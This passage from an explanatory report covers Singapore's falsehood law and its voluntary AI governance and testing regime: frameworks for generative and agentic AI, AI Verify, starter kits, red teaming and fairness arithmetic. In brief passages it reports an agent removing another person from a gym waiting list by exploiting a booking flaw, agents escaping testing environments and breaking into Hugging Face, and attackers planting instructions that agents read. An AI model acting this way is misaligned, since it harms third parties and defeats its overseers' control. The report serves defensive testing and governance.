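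But the post stays up only if the publisher accepts the notice on the government's terms, and Parliament argued over those terms in 2023. The government had ordered Asia Sentinel, an online news site covering the region, to put a notice on its main page as well as on the article. Singh did not object to the notice on the article, but he objected to one on a page that did not contain the statement. He also said the government's action had cut off Singaporeans' access to the site's other stories. Janil Puthucheary, speaking for the government, answered that a necessary correction "should be seen by as many readers as possible", according to the transcript in the Leader of the Opposition's *Inclusion of POFMA Correction Direction on Main Page of Asia Sentinel Website* (2023).

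Puthucheary was right that an unseen correction achieves nothing. But in the experiments, it was warnings placed beside the false claim that reduced belief. Many people who see a notice on a front page will never open the article, and to them it is mainly a warning about the publisher. Singh's position, that a prominent notice should appear on the article itself, fits the research better.

Complying with a direction does not always end the matter. One of Teo's interviewees, who was both an activist and an academic, valued the law's clarity because a person who posted the notice could not then face criminal sanctions. Posting the notice does prevent prosecution for breaching the order, but not for the separate section 7 crime of spreading a harmful falsehood. The Civicus Monitor reported that three members of the Transformative Justice Collective, including Annamalai, were summoned to an investigation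 under section 7 over posts on which they had already complied with directions. If investigators do this often, posting the notice will start to look like an admission, and the safest course will be to say nothing in the first place.

The public mostly sides with the government. Lim and Perrault (2020), in *Perceptions of News Sharing and Fake News in Singapore*, found that people trusted government channels more than local news and far more than social media. In the RSIS survey, over half agreed that POFMA stops falsehoods from spreading, though only a little over a third thought it stops people from creating them. Even the critics Kai Xiang Teo interviewed said Singaporeans of all political leanings saw fake news as a threat and the law as a necessary response.

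Wu (2026), in *Building Legislative Legitimacy of "Fake News" Laws*, argues that to be legitimate, such a law needs authorities whom people trust, fair procedure, and values that the government and the public share. Singapore is strong on trust but weaker on procedure, because a minister makes the first judgment. Popular support is also weak evidence about the harm that critics allege, because that harm falls on the few hundred people who write about politics for a living or a cause, and a national sample will contain hardly any of them.

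## The voluntary AI governance frameworks

Companies can ignore the Model AI Governance Framework without breaking the law, whereas ignoring a correction direction under the online falsehoods law is an offence. Later editions of the framework add to the earlier ones, so a company that runs an AI agent in 2026 still needs the 2020 text.

### The editions for traditional and generative AI

The first edition and its 2020 revision cover four areas, including internal governance, operations management, and communication with customers. Under the framework, a company decides who is responsible for its AI system and trains those people. It records where its data came from, checks the data for bias, and keeps testing the model as conditions change. It also tells customers that AI is involved and gives them a way to ask for a review of a decision.

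The remaining area is the degree of human involvement. The company estimates how likely the system is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be, then picks one of three arrangements. A person can make the final decision, as a doctor does when software suggests a diagnosis. A person can supervise and step in, like a driver following satellite navigation. The software can also act alone, as when an online shop recommends products. The company does not need outside approval for its estimates.

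In May 2024 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation published an edition for generative AI, which has nine dimensions.

| Dimension | What the 2024 edition proposes |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Divide responsibility among model makers, application developers and hosts by how much each controls; consider insurance that pays without proof of fault |
| Data | Clarify how privacy and copyright law apply to training data |
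| Trusted development and deployment | Follow common safety practices and disclose key facts about a model, as on a food label |
| Incident reporting | Set up channels for reporting failures and fixing them |
| Testing and assurance | Have outside parties test systems against common standards |
| Security | Develop defences against new kinds of attack on models |
| Content provenance | Mark generated content so that people can tell where it came from |
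| Safety and alignment research | Cooperate across borders on keeping models in line with human intentions |
| AI for public good | Widen access, train workers and limit energy use |

Content provenance covers two techniques. A watermark is a signal hidden in the image, sound or text itself, while cryptographic provenance attaches a signed record of who made a file and how others edited it. Either helps only if ordinary users can see and check the information, so IMDA proposed working with publishers to display it.

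Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of a new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes the 2024 edition as meant to foster a broader "trusted ecosystem". Much of the edition is beyond what any single firm can do. A Singapore retailer that rents a chatbot from an American supplier, for example, has little control over the training data or the watermark. In practice, Singapore is using this edition to tell governments and the few large model makers what it would like to see.

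### The edition for AI agents

The agentic edition goes back to advising individual companies. Teo launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) called it the first of its kind. IMDA issued version 1.5 on 20 May and updated it on 5 June.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) covers four areas: limiting risk in advance, keeping humans accountable, technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. It measures an agent by its "action-space" (what its tools and permissions let it do) and its autonomy (how far it chooses its own steps). A company can reduce risk by limiting either. The May version added risks that arise when several agents interact. One agent might give refunds to settle complaints quickly while another blocks them to protect revenue, and pricing agents at rival firms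 might converge on the same high price without any instruction to collude.

Suppose a travel company offers an agent that plans a trip, books the flights and hotel, and pays for them. Several of the risk factors on IMDA's list apply to it. It handles passport and card details, its payments are hard to reverse, and it reads websites that the company does not control, where an attacker could plant instructions for it to follow.

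The company would start by limiting what the agent can reach. It could connect the agent to a fixed set of airlines and hotels, because an agent with a full web browser can do almost anything a person can do online. It would also build the spending cap into the payment tool. IMDA prefers this to writing "do not spend more than S$2,000" in the agent's instructions, which the agent may stop following or an attacker may override. A payroll agent at the Hong Kong firm Terminal 3, one of the framework's case studies, works similarly. A human resources director sets a ceiling before each monthly run, secure hardware blocks any payment outside it, and the agent has no access to salaries or bank details. A travel company could keep card and passport numbers from its agent the same way.

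The customer would then approve each payment, since IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that need a human decision. Customers could set an amount below which the agent can buy without asking. The agent should also ask for approval of unusual choices, such as an itinerary with two needless stopovers. Each request should be short and state the risk plainly, for instance that the fare is non-refundable. If the customer does not answer, the agent should not buy.

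IMDA recognises that people stop reading approval requests. It suggests tracking how often users reject a proposal and how quickly they respond, because very few rejections or very fast replies may mean they approve everything without checking. A low rejection rate is ambiguous, since a good travel agent would also get few rejections.

The company's log would record the agent's plan, every booking tool it used, every approval and every blocked attempt. It would also list the agent under its own unique identity and show whether it was acting for a named customer. IMDA cautions that a model's written reasoning may not accurately explain what it did, so the record of actions would be better evidence in a dispute.

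Before launch, the company would test whether the agent follows its rules and uses the right tools in the right order. Finally, it would tell customers that they are dealing with an agent, what the agent can do and what data it can see. It would also name a contact in case the agent malfunctions, as the law firm Rajah & Tann notes in its summary, *Supporting the Safe Adoption of Agentic AI*.

Payment is the weakest part for now. In November 2026 Chia Der Jiun, the head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, warned consumers not to give AI agents their financial account logins because safeguards were still too weak. MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol that banks can use to check an agent's identity and authority, according to Goh (2026), in *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*. Until it exists, the travel company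 can follow IMDA's advice and use one of the standard protocols technology firms are developing for agent purchases.

### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong

Under the framework, if an AI agent books a non-refundable hotel for the wrong week, the company that deployed it remains accountable, but the framework does not specify who bears the cost. Rajah & Tann's lawyers noted that it is still legally unclear how to divide liability among the firms that build and deploy an agent, and how far an agent's autonomous actions bind the person or company it acts for.

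Singapore's Court of Appeal gave a partial answer in its 2020 decision *Quoine v B2C2*. It held that deals made by trading software at about 250 times the market price were binding. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. That software followed fixed rules, and the court's reasoning is much harder to apply to an agent built on a large language model, whose developer cannot predict each step.

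Ministers have not filled the gap. In October 2026 Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in the digital ministry, told Parliament that the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks for more autonomous AI agents (CNA, *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*, 2026). On 4 November Tin Pei Ling, an MP, proposed a national registry where anyone could verify an agent's identity and mandate. Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state, replied that confidence depends on knowing an agent's identity, what it may do and who is accountable for it.

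AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports several projects that Lau said were under way. MAS is working with banks and AI firms on a system that would check an agent's authority before a transaction goes through and keep records for auditors. IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and others whether the internet's domain name system, which matches web addresses to computers, could also identify agents. GovTech, the government's technology agency, is building a registry of public-sector agents and the officers responsible for them. Lau left open whether a national registry would follow.

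"Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us," she said. All three projects would help an injured customer find the responsible party, which is valuable, but none determines what that party owes. Until courts or Parliament decide, that will mostly depend on the travel company's contract with the customer, which the company writes.

### Why there is no general AI law

Officials have said they want to understand how people use the technology before they legislate. Lee Wan Sie, an IMDA director, told CNBC in June 2023 that Singapore was not looking at regulating AI at the time, but that regulation might come later. Lau gave a similar answer in November 2026, saying Singapore would work with industry and build on emerging standards, then see whether more was needed. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls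 the policy a practical and balanced approach that leaves "space for innovation".

Other laws still bind companies that use AI. The Personal Data Protection Act 2012 applies when a company trains or runs a system on personal data, and the privacy regulator can fine it up to S$1 million, or 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore if that is higher. Medical software that diagnoses patients needs approval as a medical device. Contract and negligence law also apply. These laws cover many of the harms an AI system can cause, but usually only after the harm has happened, and none makes a company test an agent before release.

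Finance comes closest to having binding AI rules. MAS issued 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018, as Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* recounts, and full guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the main expectations, which are that institutions have clear accountability for AI risks, manage those risks from design to retirement, cover AI they buy from others, and scale these measures to the risk. The 2025 draft also expected a firm-wide inventory of AI systems, according to MLex's *Singapore proposes AI risk management guidelines for financial institutions* (2025).

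MAS's guidelines on AI risk management apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts on oversight and risk management systems start on 7 October 2027, and the parts on life-cycle controls start a year later. Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS will also consult in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents.

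Breaching an MAS guideline is not normally an offence. But MAS licenses and inspects the firms concerned and considers their compliance when it assesses how risky they are, so a bank has a strong reason to comply. In the travel example, the guidelines would cover the bank or payment firm that moves the money, while the travel company that built the agent would have only IMDA's advice.

### Whether voluntary rules change anything

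Critics of voluntary rules say that guidance without penalties mostly reaches companies that were already careful. The agentic edition is open to this criticism because IMDA leaves each company to decide whether the risk that remains after applying its limits is "of a tolerable level". Much of that risk may fall on the company's customers.

The framework's case studies show how far companies can stretch the advice. IMDA recommends giving agents the least access they need. Yet Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, says it built an internal system of 26 agents to have access to as much information as possible. IMDA included the company for the stricter controls on its one public-facing agent. Dayos, a software company, lets an agent handle 60% of its internal IT tickets, including access requests, with no engineer involved, because it says the actions are fully reversible. But withdrawing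 access granted by mistake does not undo any copying of data in the meantime. A regulator who inspected these systems would probably have asked about both practices.

The companies concerned also help to write the advice. IMDA consulted large technology firms and companies that sell AI testing when it drew up the January text, according to Computer Weekly's *Singapore debuts world’s first governance framework for agentic AI*, which quotes approving comments from Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and the testing firm Resaro. Version 1.5 incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies, and the protocols it cites for purchases by agents come from OpenAI, Google and Alipay. There may be no neutral alternative yet, and these firms know the technology best. But IMDA does not publish an equally prominent set of case studies from customers harmed by an agent.

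The same revision supports the government's reply that early rules would be wrong. A statute that copied the January text would have needed amendment within four months to deal with interacting agents. But both versions had the same basic duties to name the people responsible, keep records, and get approval for irreversible actions. Parliament could put those duties into law and leave the technical detail to guidance.

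The second part of the reply is that strict rules would drive firms away. Singapore's market is small, so a company loses little by launching elsewhere first. But the large platforms have stayed in Singapore despite POFMA's fines, probably because attaching a notice to a post costs much less than redesigning a product for one small market. The argument is therefore good against rules unique to Singapore but much weaker against duties that companies already meet elsewhere.

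There is little evidence of uptake. Comments from 60 companies show that firms read the framework, and the case studies show that some work in the way it recommends. OCBC, a large Singapore bank, uses agents to draft memos on the sources of private clients' wealth, but people make every decision. The drugmaker MSD sorts agents into five levels and reviews the more independent ones more strictly. These are companies' accounts of their own systems, and they don't show how many firms changed anything because of the framework. A bank and a drugmaker would need controls like these anyway.

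### Matching American and international standards

Singapore tries to keep its advice close to what companies do for larger markets. The most widely used American guide, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is also voluntary and divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In October 2023, IMDA and NIST published a "crosswalk", a table showing which parts of AI Verify correspond to which parts of the American framework. IMDA has also matched AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, which outside auditors can certify companies against.

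Matching the frameworks reduces duplicated paperwork, because a company can use one set of records for customers in Singapore and the United States. This matters more to Singapore than to a large economy, which can set its own requirements and expect firms to adapt. Matching also gives a small state a part in writing the common vocabulary. The agentic edition in turn takes its definition of an agent from the International AI Safety Report, a review by scientists from many countries.

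A crosswalk shows only that two documents cover the same topics. A company that meets a point in AI Verify may have done less than an American customer or an ISO auditor would expect on the matching point, and they cannot judge from the crosswalk how well the company did the work.

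## How the AI tests work

A company can use AI Verify to support its claim that it follows one of these frameworks, both with a checklist of documents and procedures and with software that runs tests on the company's own machines. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation have since added a starter kit for testing applications built on large language models, a second kit for AI agents, and Project Moonshot, a tool that automates many of the language-model tests.

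### The AI Verify checklist

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* gives the number of checks under each of 11 principles. They add up to 106.

| Principle | What the company should aim for | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Tell people affected by a system what it does and how it uses their data | 15 |
| Explainability | Be able to work out which factors led to a decision | 1 |
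| Reproducibility | Keep enough records for someone else to get the same result | 10 |
| Safety | Find possible harms and reduce them to a tolerable level | 17 |
| Security | Protect the system and its data from intruders | 14 |
| Robustness | Keep the system working when inputs are unexpected or hostile | 10 |
| Fairness | Avoid unintended discrimination | 6 |
| Data governance | Know where the data came from and how good it is | 4 |
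| Accountability | Make people in the organisation answerable for the system | 14 |
| Human agency and oversight | Let people step in at the right points | 9 |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | Benefit people and the planet | 6 |

Each check consists of a desired outcome, a process for reaching it and evidence that the company carried out the process. For example, one transparency process is to tell customers that a product uses AI, and the evidence is a copy of the message. The company marks the check "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and can add an explanation.

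Most of the evidence is paperwork, such as policies, logs and risk assessments. This has some value, because a bank that must show a log of its loan model's decisions has to keep one, and the log will help when a customer complains. But a policy document doesn't show whether staff follow the policy. To find out, an auditor would have to watch them work or sample old decisions.

In May 2025 the AI Verify Foundation extended its checklist to generative AI, adding checks such as labelling generated content and running safety tests. According to the checklist, after those tests the company asks its own staff, such as the system's owner, the product manager or the risk team, whether the scores are good enough. A product manager may also have a launch date to meet, which could influence that judgment.

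### What the software measures

The AI Verify software tests three of the 11 principles: fairness, explainability and robustness. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, it handles models that work on images or tables of data. Such a model might, for example, classify loan applicants by whether they are likely to default, or predict a number such as a house price. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) stated that the software could not test generative AI, so language models needed separate tools.

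Company staff load a file containing the trained model, along with test data, into the software. It runs the data through the model and analyzes the outputs, but does not examine the model's inner workings. Because the tests run in-house, the company does not have to show its model or customer records to anyone. The drawback is that no outsider sees how the company chose the test data.

The fairness test compares how often the model is wrong about different groups, such as men and women. The robustness test blurs the images or alters the test data in ways meant to change the model's answers, then measures how much accuracy falls.

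The main explainability method is Shapley values, a technique from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. The software treats each input, such as income or age in a model that predicts loan defaults, as a player and the prediction as the payoff. Each input's share is the average change in the prediction when that input is added to different combinations of the others. An input with a large share strongly influences the model's predictions, but this does not establish that it causes people to default.

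### What a report contains

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) is a 71-page example about an invented credit-risk model. The imaginary company answered "yes" to 32 of the 85 checks then in use, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24. For each principle with a "no", the report names the missing measures, describes the risk and makes a recommendation.

In the tests, the model is right 50% of the time on the original data, the same as tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question, and 26% of the time on the altered data. The report warns that the model may not be robust. Gender and race are among the eight inputs that drive its predictions, but the fairness charts show gaps of at most four percentage points between the genders. The report recommends no further action if the company considers those gaps acceptable.

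None of these results is labelled "failed". The summary page lists three out of three tests as run successfully, which means only that the software finished them. AI Verify sets no ethical standards of its own, so the foundation's primer describes it as having "no pass or fail". There is a sound argument for this, since a gap that hardly matters in film recommendations could be illegal in lending. But readers must then interpret the results themselves, and a small business choosing a supplier may not know that a drop from 50% to 26% is very bad.

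Only unmodified reports from the foundation's software count as AI Verify reports, but a company can still choose test data that favors its system or mark an inconvenient check "not applicable".

### The starter kit for language-model applications

Language models are harder to test than a loan model because they write free text and may answer the same question differently each time. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), published in January, sets out three steps for a company to follow before launch:

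1. Identify the relevant risks, decide how much testing they deserve and set a threshold for each.
2. Test the application.
3. Assess the results, then launch, or fix the faults and test again.

The kit covers five risks. For each, the company first tests the whole application's output and then, if necessary, its parts.

| Risk | Questions about the whole application | Parts to examine |
|---|---|---|
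| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Does it answer correctly within its subject and decline questions outside it? | The search step that fetches documents |
| Bias in decisions | Do results differ between groups, or change with an irrelevant detail? | The model, its standing instructions, the input filter |
| Undesirable content | What harmful material can users get from it, and how easily? Does it refuse harmless requests? | Input and output filters, standing instructions |
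| Data leakage | What sensitive data can users get from it, and how easily? | Filters, standing instructions |
| Adversarial prompts | Does it resist attacks typed by a user or hidden in a document it reads? | Filters, standing instructions |

Companies rarely have the money to test for everything. IMDA gives the example of a medical chatbot that summarises patients' histories and advises staff on how urgently to treat them. Missing a condition or giving some groups worse care would be serious. IMDA suggests that data leaks and attacks could matter less because only staff use the system, and that a small test is enough for these lesser risks. That seems too lenient for a tool that handles patients' records, since hospital staff might use it to look up people they know.

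### Testing the whole and testing the parts

In output testing, the tester types in questions and judges the answers as a customer would, without looking at the application's inner workings. Component testing examines the application's filters, its model, its standing instructions (the "system prompt") and the search step that fetches documents for the model to use.

If a shop's chatbot gives the wrong refund period, output testing finds the error. Component testing shows whether the search step fetched an old policy or the model misinterpreted the right one, which need different repairs. Component testing can also expose a fault behind a correct answer, such as when the search step fetches irrelevant documents but the model produces the right answer from its training. Testers can examine a component by itself, or switch it off and see how the application's behavior changes.

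IMDA advises judging a long answer by breaking it into separate claims and calculating its precision and completeness. Precision is the share of the application's claims that are right, and completeness is the share of the expected claims that the application made. If a full answer about refunds contains five facts, and the chatbot makes four claims of which three are right, its precision is 75% and its completeness is 60%. A shop might care most about precision, because a customer can ask a follow-up question, while a lawyer searching a contract for every relevant clause needs completeness.

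A company that rents its model from a large supplier can usually test and change everything except the model, so component testing may reveal a fault it cannot fix. IMDA acknowledges that retraining is often not feasible and recommends adjusting the instructions and filters first. If that does not help, the company may have to switch to another model.

### Benchmarks and red teaming

A benchmark tests an AI system with a fixed set of questions, a scoring measure and a grader. The grader can be a person, a simple rule such as an exact match with the right answer, or another language model given marking instructions. A language model is cheap and can mark free text, but it may give longer answers higher marks or mark the same reply differently on different days. IMDA therefore wants human experts to check a sample of the model's marks.

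In red teaming, a tester probes a system for weaknesses and adapts to each reply. Testers may pose as attackers or as confused but innocent users. In late 2024 IMDA and the organisation Humane Intelligence ran an exercise in which cultural and language specialists from nine Asian countries used their own languages to look for stereotypes in language models. They found cultural bias in everyday use as well as under attack. Gender bias was the most common kind, often in situations involving caregiving.

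Human testers are slow and expensive, so some firms use one model to attack another. When the testing firm Prism Eval tested Changi Airport's customer chatbot, its software rewrote each prompt based on how unsafe or misleading the previous reply was. This method finds unusual cases that people would not have thought of.

Benchmarks suit risks that a company can foresee, and their scores are comparable because every application gets the same questions. Red teaming is better for finding unexpected failures and testing long conversations, but its results depend heavily on who is attacking the system. A finding of "no serious failures" is much weaker evidence after two days of testing by a company's own staff than after a month of testing by hired specialists.

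### Choosing a threshold and a sample size

IMDA's short answer on whether one baseline could apply to all applications is no. An invented fact in a poetry app does little harm, while an invented fact in an immigration screening tool could ruin someone's life, so each organisation sets its own pass mark. IMDA suggests several starting points:

- a legal requirement, if the industry has one
- the performance of the people who did the job before
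- the scores of similar applications
- the safety of the underlying model or of the application's previous version
- a quick trial on part of the test set, if nothing else is available

The company should set its threshold before testing, so that it cannot choose one to fit the results. It may raise or lower the threshold later if it documents the evidence for the change.

The threshold should be zero for material on child sexual abuse or terrorism. If any test prompt produces it, the developer should fix the fault and test again until none does. Litmus, a testing service that GovTech built for government agencies, offers about 1,600 prompts and by default requires 95% of replies to be safe. An application could therefore give about 80 unsafe replies to the full set and still meet the threshold, but a single seriously misleading reply to a citizen triggers an investigation, whatever the overall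 score.

The zero thresholds weaken the case against a universal baseline, because some failures are unacceptable in almost any product and IMDA has already named several. A regulator could require every public chatbot to pass tests for those failures and let each company set its own accuracy standard. IMDA is right that no single accuracy figure could suit both a poetry app and a medical one.

IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more edge cases when the stakes are higher. It also recommends running the tests more than once. A company short of money can run the full set once and repeat only selected prompts, such as those that led to borderline replies.

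### A fairness test with invented numbers

A parity test compares results across groups. Suppose a company uses a language-model application to shortlist job applicants. In a trial, the application shortlists 80 of 200 applicants from group A and 60 of 200 from group B. The rates are 40% and 30%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives a ratio of 0.75.

One common yardstick is the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 may indicate bias and deserves a closer look. The application falls below this threshold. It would have passed if the company had set the threshold at 0.7, or if it had shortlisted only four more people from group B.

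The sample is also too small to measure the gap precisely. The standard error of the gap is the square root of (0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 200) + (0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200), or about 4.7 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 10-point gap, from roughly 1 to 19 points. The groups probably do differ, but the difference could be trivial or very large. A similar calculation for the ratio gives a range from about 0.57 to 0.98, so the company cannot tell from this trial whether the true ratio is above or below 0.8. If the rates stayed at 40% and 30%, it would need about 3,500 applicants in each group to find out.

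The test so far does not account for which applicants were qualified. Suppose experienced recruiters judged 120 applicants in group A and 80 in group B to be qualified. The application shortlists 60% of the qualified applicants in each group (72 of 120 and 48 of 80) and 10% of the unqualified ones (8 of 80 and 12 of 120). The error rates are identical, but 90% of the people shortlisted from group A are qualified, compared with 80% from group B.

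| What the company requires | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of shortlisting rates of at least 0.8 | 0.75 | Fail |
| Ratio of shortlisting rates of at least 0.7 | 0.75 | Pass |
| Qualified people have the same chance in both groups | 60% and 60% | Pass |
| Unqualified people have the same chance in both groups | 10% and 10% | Pass |
| Shortlisted people are equally likely to be qualified | 90% and 80% | Fail |

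IMDA points out that no system can satisfy every measure of fairness at once, and recommends choosing a measure that suits the system's purpose. A company that mainly wants to avoid missing good candidates, and has a person reviewing the shortlist, can look at qualified people's chances of being shortlisted. If nobody reviews the shortlist, the company may care more about how reliable it is. But a company that calculates every measure and publishes only the one it passed can mislead people with accurate numbers, so the advice to set thresholds before testing is especially important here.

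The recruiters' judgements could also be unfair. If the recruiters had underrated people in group B for years, the application could match their judgements perfectly and repeat the unfairness. IMDA notes that its tests measure whether the system treats groups consistently against a set of reference answers, so someone still has to judge whether those answers were fair.

A perturbation test needs no reference answers. The company takes 200 CVs and makes a copy of each, changing only "female" to "male". Suppose the decision differs for 14 pairs, a rate of 7%, and the male version does better in 12 of them. Since language models vary between runs, the company should also submit the unchanged CVs twice to see how many decisions change at random. Random changes would favour each gender about equally, and would produce a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 only about once in 80 tries, so the application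 is probably reacting to gender.

Removing the word "female" from a CV may not remove every clue to the applicant's gender. In Singapore, "completed National Service" suggests that the applicant is a male citizen, so testers should change clues like this too. The testing firm Asenion used a similar method on a recruitment tool from the Taiwanese company Mind Interview. Asenion kept the interview answers identical, varied the invented candidates' gender and race, and applied the four-fifths rule to the scores.

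### What Project Moonshot automates

Project Moonshot automates the repetitive part of this work. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, the user selects an application or model, enters its access key and picks a test. The software then sends the test prompts to the application or model, collects the replies and has them graded. Moonshot can also generate attacks for red teaming and put the results into a standard report, according to an introductory leaflet from the AI Verify Foundation (2024).

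The user still chooses the risks and thresholds, and must supply most of the questions for two of the five risks, bias in decisions and data leakage. IMDA recommends no ready-made benchmark for these two because they depend on what the application decides and which records it can access. For the other risks, public benchmarks often miss local norms, laws and slang. A joke about religious food rules may be harmless in one country and blasphemous in another, and mocking the monarchy is illegal in Thailand. Singaporeans may ask about drugs or vaping in slang that a foreign test would not include.

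IMDA is therefore developing benchmarks of its own. The table gives the position in January 2026.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore Factuality Benchmark | General facts about Singapore | In development, due in Moonshot in 2026 |
| Singapore Legal Benchmark | Knowledge of Singapore's law | In development, due in Moonshot in 2026 |
| Singapore Undesirable Content Benchmark | Content that is socially harmful or illegal in Singapore | In development, due in Moonshot in 2026 |
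| ASEAN Factuality Benchmark | General facts about ASEAN | In development, due in stages from 2026 |
| ASEAN Undesirable Content Benchmark | Content that is socially harmful or illegal in ASEAN | In development, due in stages from 2026 |
| RabakBench, from GovTech | Harmful content in Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English), Chinese, Malay and Tamil | Available |
| SGHateCheck | Hateful content in Singlish, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil, with over 20,000 prompts | Available |
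| AILuminate Safety Benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons | Harmful or illegal content in a Western context | Nine of its 12 categories available in Moonshot |

IMDA suggests using the two local alternatives until its own content benchmark is ready. Moonshot includes all of AILuminate's categories except privacy, intellectual property and defamation.

The kit's examples of illegal content include sexual abuse material, instructions for crimes and help with weapons of mass destruction, but not the false statements of fact that POFMA covers. A chatbot that misdescribes a government policy would instead do badly on accuracy, if the test asked about that policy.

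Someone also has to write the correct answers for a test of general facts about Singapore. That is easy when the question is who the first prime minister was, but it would be harder if the test asked how prosecutors decide whom to charge. IMDA, which writes the answers, also houses the POFMA Office. On such questions, developers who want a good score would have reason to teach their chatbots the official version. IMDA could avoid the problem by using only uncontested facts, or by publishing its questions and answers for others to criticise.

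### The starter kit for AI agents

On 14 October 2026 IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, announced a second kit, for testing AI agents before deployment. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists its four steps: identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and the logs, then keep monitoring and retesting. Because agents can act as well as answer, testers use the logs to check both whether the result was right and how the agent reached it.

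Ng mentioned an agent in Australia whose user had asked it to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). A test that checked only whether the user was closer to getting a place would have counted this as a success, but the kit's five kinds of check would have covered more than that.

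| Check | Question about the gym agent |
|---|---|
| Tools | Did it use only the booking functions that it was meant to use? |
| Data | Did it look at other customers' bookings? |
| Decisions | When did it choose to remove someone instead of waiting or asking its user? |
| Permissions | Did it change a record that its user had no right to change? |
| Safeguards | Did anything block the change, raise an alarm or ask a person to approve it? |

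The kit also contains case studies of how to adapt the tests to different systems, and more than 20 companies that build or test agents helped to draw it up. Companies in the region have started with cautious uses. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing agentic AI systems in the real world* describes an event where a speaker from OCBC presented an agent system for taking on new clients. IBM's speaker said that most of its clients in the region were keen on agents that carry out several steps with software tools, but were limiting the agents' autonomy for now. A bank would find the log as useful as the finished file on a client, because the log would show which records the agent opened and which sources it relied on.

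Reading long logs by hand is slow, so engineers are working on ways to automate it. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, propose recording each step in a standard format and writing rules that a computer can check. For the gym agent, one rule could forbid altering someone else's booking. They also replace the model's live replies with fixed ones, so engineers can repeat a run exactly and find the step that went wrong. This is good for finding faults in the software around the model, but testers also need live runs to see how the model behaves in new situations.

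### What the tests miss

These kits test products, so a company learns little from them about what the underlying model could do if someone else used it. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* presents this focus as deliberate, because much of the work on AI testing covers models and neglects the complete applications built on them. The starter kit includes prompts about dangerous weapons, but they test whether the application refuses to help. They do not measure the model's knowledge of these weapons or what it could do if someone got past the refusal.

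This matters because some recent failures began with the models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped their testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Anthropic, Meta and Google later reported similar incidents, according to Chee. A shop testing its refund chatbot has neither the skill nor any reason to look for such abilities, so it has to rely on the model's maker and on government bodies such as the Singapore AI Safety Institute (AISI). Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"* describes an exercise in which several countries' institutes tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The shop's test report would be more useful if it named the model and linked to the results of such tests.

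Small tests can miss rare failures. If an application gets through 100 prompts without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, an application that answers 10,000 questions a day would fail about 300 times a day. IMDA acknowledges that finding rare failures by running very large numbers of prompts may be impractical, and estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts per risk. That estimate is too low. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is about 63%, and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts. IMDA's estimate is about right for a failure rate of 0.1%, which is ten times higher.

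Even the corrected number assumes that the test prompts resemble what users will type. Attackers differ from average users because they look for a prompt that works and then share it. Red teaming helps because testers can search where failure seems likely, but if they find no failures, they cannot calculate a failure rate from that result.

Changes after testing may be the hardest gap to close. The supplier may update the model, the company may edit the model's instructions, and new users may ask different questions. IMDA calls a test before launch a snapshot and recommends scheduled checks on a small part of the original test set, new questions when users report problems, and a repeat of the original tests after any significant change. A company that rents its model may not always know when the supplier has changed it. The kit is voluntary, so a customer who sees an old score has to ask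 whether anyone has run the tests since.

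## Who does the testing and what it proves

The government designed AI Verify for companies to test their own systems. Since 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation have also tried to involve outside testers, first by introducing companies to specialist testing firms and then by accrediting some of those firms. The aim is AI assurance, which means checking an AI system and reporting the result so that people other than its maker can rely on it, though so far the checking has progressed further than the reporting.

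### The 2025 pilot

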